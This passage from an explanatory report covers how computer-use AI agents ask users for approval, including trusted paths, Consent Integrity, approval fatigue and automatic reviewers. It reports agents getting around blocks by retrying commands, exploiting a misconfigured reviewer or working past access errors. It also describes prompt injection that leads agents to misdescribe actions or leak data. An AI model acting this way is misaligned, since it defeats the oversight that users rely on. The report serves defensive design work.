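| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy cut the rate by more than half for each GPT-5.6 model but made little difference to GPT-6 Astra, which already made far fewer mistakes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy prevented most unauthorized payments but only lowered the rate of unauthorized messages to outsiders from 12.9% to 8.4%. Whether a message needs approval may be harder to judge than whether a payment does.

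These results come from OpenAI models that predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI also does not say that any of these confirmation tests included on-screen text telling the agent not to ask. The email that led Claude to delete messages in 2025 included such an instruction, so a model's score on ordinary tasks may overstate how reliably it asks during an attack.

### Training a model to ask and making the harness ask

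In these tests, the model mostly had to recognize for itself when to pause. OpenAI trains its models to follow both its own policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that the developer can adjust. OpenAI can therefore change the rules quickly if it finds a problem. A trained model can detect a risk that no developer listed. But it reads the screen before deciding whether to ask the user, so injected text can affect that decision.

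An action gate requires the user's confirmation regardless of the model's judgment, but it may miss a risky button that an app has disguised. Combining the gate with the model's own judgment makes sense because the model may detect a risk that the harness has misclassified, and the harness may stop a payment that the model has wrongly treated as approved by the user.

Operator also had a "watch mode" for sites where mistakes could be especially harmful, such as email services. According to OpenAI, Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page. This protection doesn't depend on classifying each click correctly, but the user has to supervise work they wanted to delegate.

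A refusal needs enforcement too, because an agent may look for another way to do what it was told not to do. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex in which a second model can block a command. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of Auto-review. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts.

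Both models were more persistent when the obstacle came from the software they were using, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without its usual system-level safeguards.

If a user declines to pay the Station Hotel, the agent shouldn't be able to make the same booking through a travel site. The harness should therefore record the effect the user refused, such as paying for that room, rather than the button that would have caused it. Zhu and Wang's common description of actions would help because it identifies the effect whichever route the agent takes.

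## How can the user know that an approval request is genuine?

When an agent asks for confirmation, the user must also rely on what the screen shows. A target app can display a fake request that looks like the agent's own. Even if the request is real, a misled agent may have described a harmful action as harmless.

If the harness keeps its own record of approvals, a fake request in a web page can't add to it, because only the page receives the user's click on "Approve". But the page can attach that click to its own payment button, so that the user makes the payment themselves. An app that can draw over other windows is more dangerous, because it can change the text the user sees in a genuine request. A misled agent could also click "Approve" itself if the approval window is on the desktop it controls.

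Weng (2026) reports in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that researchers have shown that a compromised coding agent can make a harmful action look harmless in its approval dialog. The vendors the researchers told treated this as outside the attacks they currently defend against.

People are not good at noticing such deception. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with an agent, such as choosing the best candidate for a job, while an attack turned the agent against them. Only 8.6% noticed a problem and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% felt confident about spotting AI risks. The study covered deception by agents in general, so it doesn't give a rate for false approval requests.

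### The trusted path

A trusted path is a channel between the user and a system's security functions that other software cannot imitate or answer. According to the *trusted path* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, only the user or those security functions can activate the channel.

Malicious programs used to steal Windows passwords by drawing a copy of the login screen, so Microsoft had users press Ctrl+Alt+Del before logging in. Ordinary programs can't intercept that combination, so a user who presses it can be confident that the next screen comes from Windows.

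*Trusted Path* (2016), an entry in a collection of design principles, quotes a requirement by Yee that the channel be "unspoofable and faithful". A flaw in Apple's macOS showed that a channel can be unspoofable without being faithful. *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?* describes the flaw, CVE-2025-31250, which affected the prompts that ask whether an app may use the camera or microphone. The operating system drew these prompts itself, so they were genuine. But a malicious app could make a prompt show one app's name while the user's answer applied to another app, because the system didn't check that the two matched. Apple fixed this in macOS Sequoia 15.5 but told the researcher that it would not fix the older Ventura and Sonoma versions.

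### What you see is what you sign

The same problem arises with digital signatures. Josang and Alfayyadh point out in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a signature's security depends on the computer that produces it as well as on the cryptography. A compromised computer could display one contract and sign another, and the signer might then be liable for terms they never saw. The principle of "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) requires the displayed document to match the signed one.

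Hardware wallets apply this principle to cryptocurrency. A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the owner's secret keys and has its own screen. The owner prepares a payment on a computer, checks the recipient and amount on the device, and presses a button there to sign. If malware on the computer changes the recipient, the device displays the changed recipient, but the owner still has to read the screen and notice the change.

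Weng identifies two reasons why agents are harder to handle than wallets. First, an agent usually writes the description the user reads, so the explanation of an action comes from the same agent that an attacker may have misled. Second, most people can understand a payment, which consists of a recipient and an amount, but an agent's action may be a command whose effect is hard to work out.

### Consent Integrity

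Weng proposes a property called Consent Integrity, which relies on a trusted *mediator* between the agent and the computer. In a computer-use agent, this would be part of the harness. Let *A* be the action the agent wants to take and R(*A*) the description the user sees. There are four conditions:

1. **Truthful rendering.** The mediator works out R(*A*) from *A* itself and doesn't rely on the agent's description.
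2. **Faithfulness.** R(*A*) includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords and whether it destroys anything permanently.
3. **Trusted path.** The user sees R(*A*) and answers through a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover or answer.
4. **Binding.** The user's consent to R(*A*) allows only *A* to run.

The macOS prompt failed the first condition even though the system drew it, because the name it displayed didn't come from the permission the system was about to record. A harness that displays a long command word for word meets the first condition but may fail the second if the command's effect is hard to recognize.

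No program can determine the effect of every possible command, so Weng settles for a weaker form of the second condition, in which the mediator puts an "uninspectable" mark on anything it can't classify. The aim is for every risky action to carry either a specific warning or that mark before it runs.

Weng built the software that analyses commands and binds approvals to them, but assumed the trusted path. The prototype also assumes complete interception, meaning the agent cannot act without going through the mediator. An accurate description may never reach the user if the trusted path fails, and the agent may act without asking if interception is incomplete.

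### Missed abuses and needless questions

Weng tested the analysis on two public collections of shell commands, which are instructions typed into a text window. GTFOBins lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and tldr-pages gives examples of normal use.

| Result | 1,330 abuses | 28,798 ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a question | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
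| Specific danger identified | 30.5% | 8.9% |

All the abuses that passed silently used programs on the mediator's list of trusted tools. A shorter list would let fewer abuses through but raise more questions about ordinary work. One set of improvements to the analysis cut the silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%, but Weng concludes that a mediator that examines only the commands can't avoid this trade-off.

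The uninspectable mark was more common on ordinary commands than on abuses, so it gives the user little reason to refuse. The 87.0% probably overstates how often a real user would see the mark, because thousands of rarely used commands each count once in the collection, while people mostly repeat a few common ones. The 10.0% is more credible than a result on Weng's own examples would be, because an earlier prototype let none of those examples through but still missed common abuses of trusted tools.

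### From commands to clicks

Truthful rendering is also possible for clicks, but it guarantees less. The confirmation card in Osaurus names the app and the button and shows any text the agent will type. The harness can check the app's identity and the text, but the button's label comes from the app. If a website has labelled a payment button "Continue", an accurate card will show that the agent is about to click "Continue". A careful design would show the user which details the harness has verified and which it has copied from the app.

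Faithfulness is much harder because a click's coordinates reveal far less about its effect than a shell command does. A mediator that followed Weng's rule strictly would probably mark most clicks as uninspectable. The browser's outgoing request, which COBRA checks, is more promising because it may contain the recipient and the amount.

The developer can create a trusted path by running the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own desktop, and showing approval requests outside it. The agent's mouse then can't reach the "Approve" button, and apps inside the virtual machine can't cover it. Those apps can still draw a fake request inside their own windows, so users should answer only in the harness's window, and preferably open that window themselves instead of clicking on a request that appears.

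The harness also has to handle requests that nobody sees. Osaurus ends the run if an action needs approval and no chat window is open to show the card. Binding also works for clicks if the harness checks that the screen hasn't changed since the user approved.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, compared with the 93% it reported a few months earlier. Most of these requests are probably for safe commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but they can do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

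Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline called approval fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. An independent replication would be valuable because Anthropic published the result to justify making an automatic reviewer the default.

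*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because of fatigue, asking more often can make an agent less safe. Suppose a harness asks about a share *d* of dangerous actions, and the user refuses a share *c*(*n*) of those requests after seeing *n* others. The share of dangerous actions stopped is

S = d × c(n)

At Anthropic's refusal rates, a harness that asks rarely but requests approval for 70% of dangerous actions would stop about 12% of them (0.70 × 17%). A harness that asks about every action would stop 5% once the user was tired. Both figures are low, which is a good reason to block the worst actions outright.

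Some users stop answering requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the harness approved actions automatically, in some cases because the user had turned off all approval requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

A harness that learns from the user's past answers may make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. A harness that treated those approvals as a preference would request approval even less often.

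### Fewer and better requests

Users could answer fewer requests if they set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. The participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the requests for those seven.

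Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the difficult decisions until the agent asked, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Not every approval was a mistake, since many people may have been happy for the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight. The comparison is also imperfect because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group that set rules.

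The content of the request matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected text leads the agent to put the raw invoice data in the file. The request to send the file then looks harmless, because the auditor is an approved recipient and nothing in the file's name suggests a problem.

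In one study, 80 people made 960 decisions with one of four kinds of approval request. One kind stated the combined effect of the agent's actions, including where the attached data had come from.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's original limits and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
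| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Whether organizing it helped further is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference between the last two rows (7.9 percentage points) included zero. People still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions with the best version.

These people refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, probably because their only task was to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. In ordinary use, unsafe requests are rare and users want to get on with their work. Reading 50 requests carefully, at 33 seconds each, would also take almost half an hour. Detailed requests therefore make the most sense for a few important actions. Li and colleagues similarly recommend warnings that interrupt the user but are easy to check.

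A consequence statement can also be wrong. In a separate test, the monitor that supplied these statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the recorded events behind it, so the user can check it. They haven't yet tested whether people notice when a statement is false.

### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a second model that answers most requests in the user's place. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands its testers saw. It stopped 800 the testers had approved and allowed only six they had refused. In October 2026, Anthropic announced it would make the reviewer the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

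*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the agent's restricted environment and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which the agent overstepped, but OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead it, and the company says the reviewer does not guarantee security.

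For Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tested both companies' reviewers on 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Some of the tasks involved operating a browser through screenshots. OpenAI's reviewer reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against the Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test is weak evidence of how much that reviewer adds. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

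Clicks are hard for automatic reviewers to judge too. Anthropic can keep its Claude Code reviewer from seeing what the agent has read because the effect of a typed command is usually clear from its text. A reviewer that received only a click's coordinates would have almost nothing to judge, but if it also received the screenshot, what the app displays could mislead it as well.

Users also need to know when an automatic reviewer is answering approval requests for them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent requests and an automatic reviewer that they could barely see or control. In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval". A draft is fairly harmless, but a user who expects a request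 before every such action may assume that the agent has done nothing when no request appears.

### A separate device

Weng considers the trusted path weakest when it is a text window on a shared computer and strongest when it is "out-of-band", meaning on a separate channel from the one the agent uses. For example, if an agent wants to pay the Station Hotel £212, the user could see the hotel's name and the amount on their phone and approve the payment there. Apps on the computer can't draw on the phone's screen, and the agent can't press the phone's buttons.

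An approval request sent to the user's phone still has to describe the action accurately. If it only repeats the agent's summary, it also repeats any false statement in it. The harness can send a description based on the action it is holding, but that description may not show what a disguised button does. For a payment, the user's bank is a better source because it receives the payment request itself, with the recipient and amount. A confirmation in the bank's app therefore doesn't depend on the button's label or on the agent's understanding of the page.

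Confirmation on a phone works only when an outside service handles the action and asks for confirmation, which rules out actions such as deleting a local file. The phone must also be out of the agent's reach. Letting the agent operate the phone, or displaying and controlling the phone's screen from the computer, would defeat the purpose. People can also approve requests on a phone as carelessly as on a computer, so it makes sense to reserve phone confirmation for payments and other serious actions.
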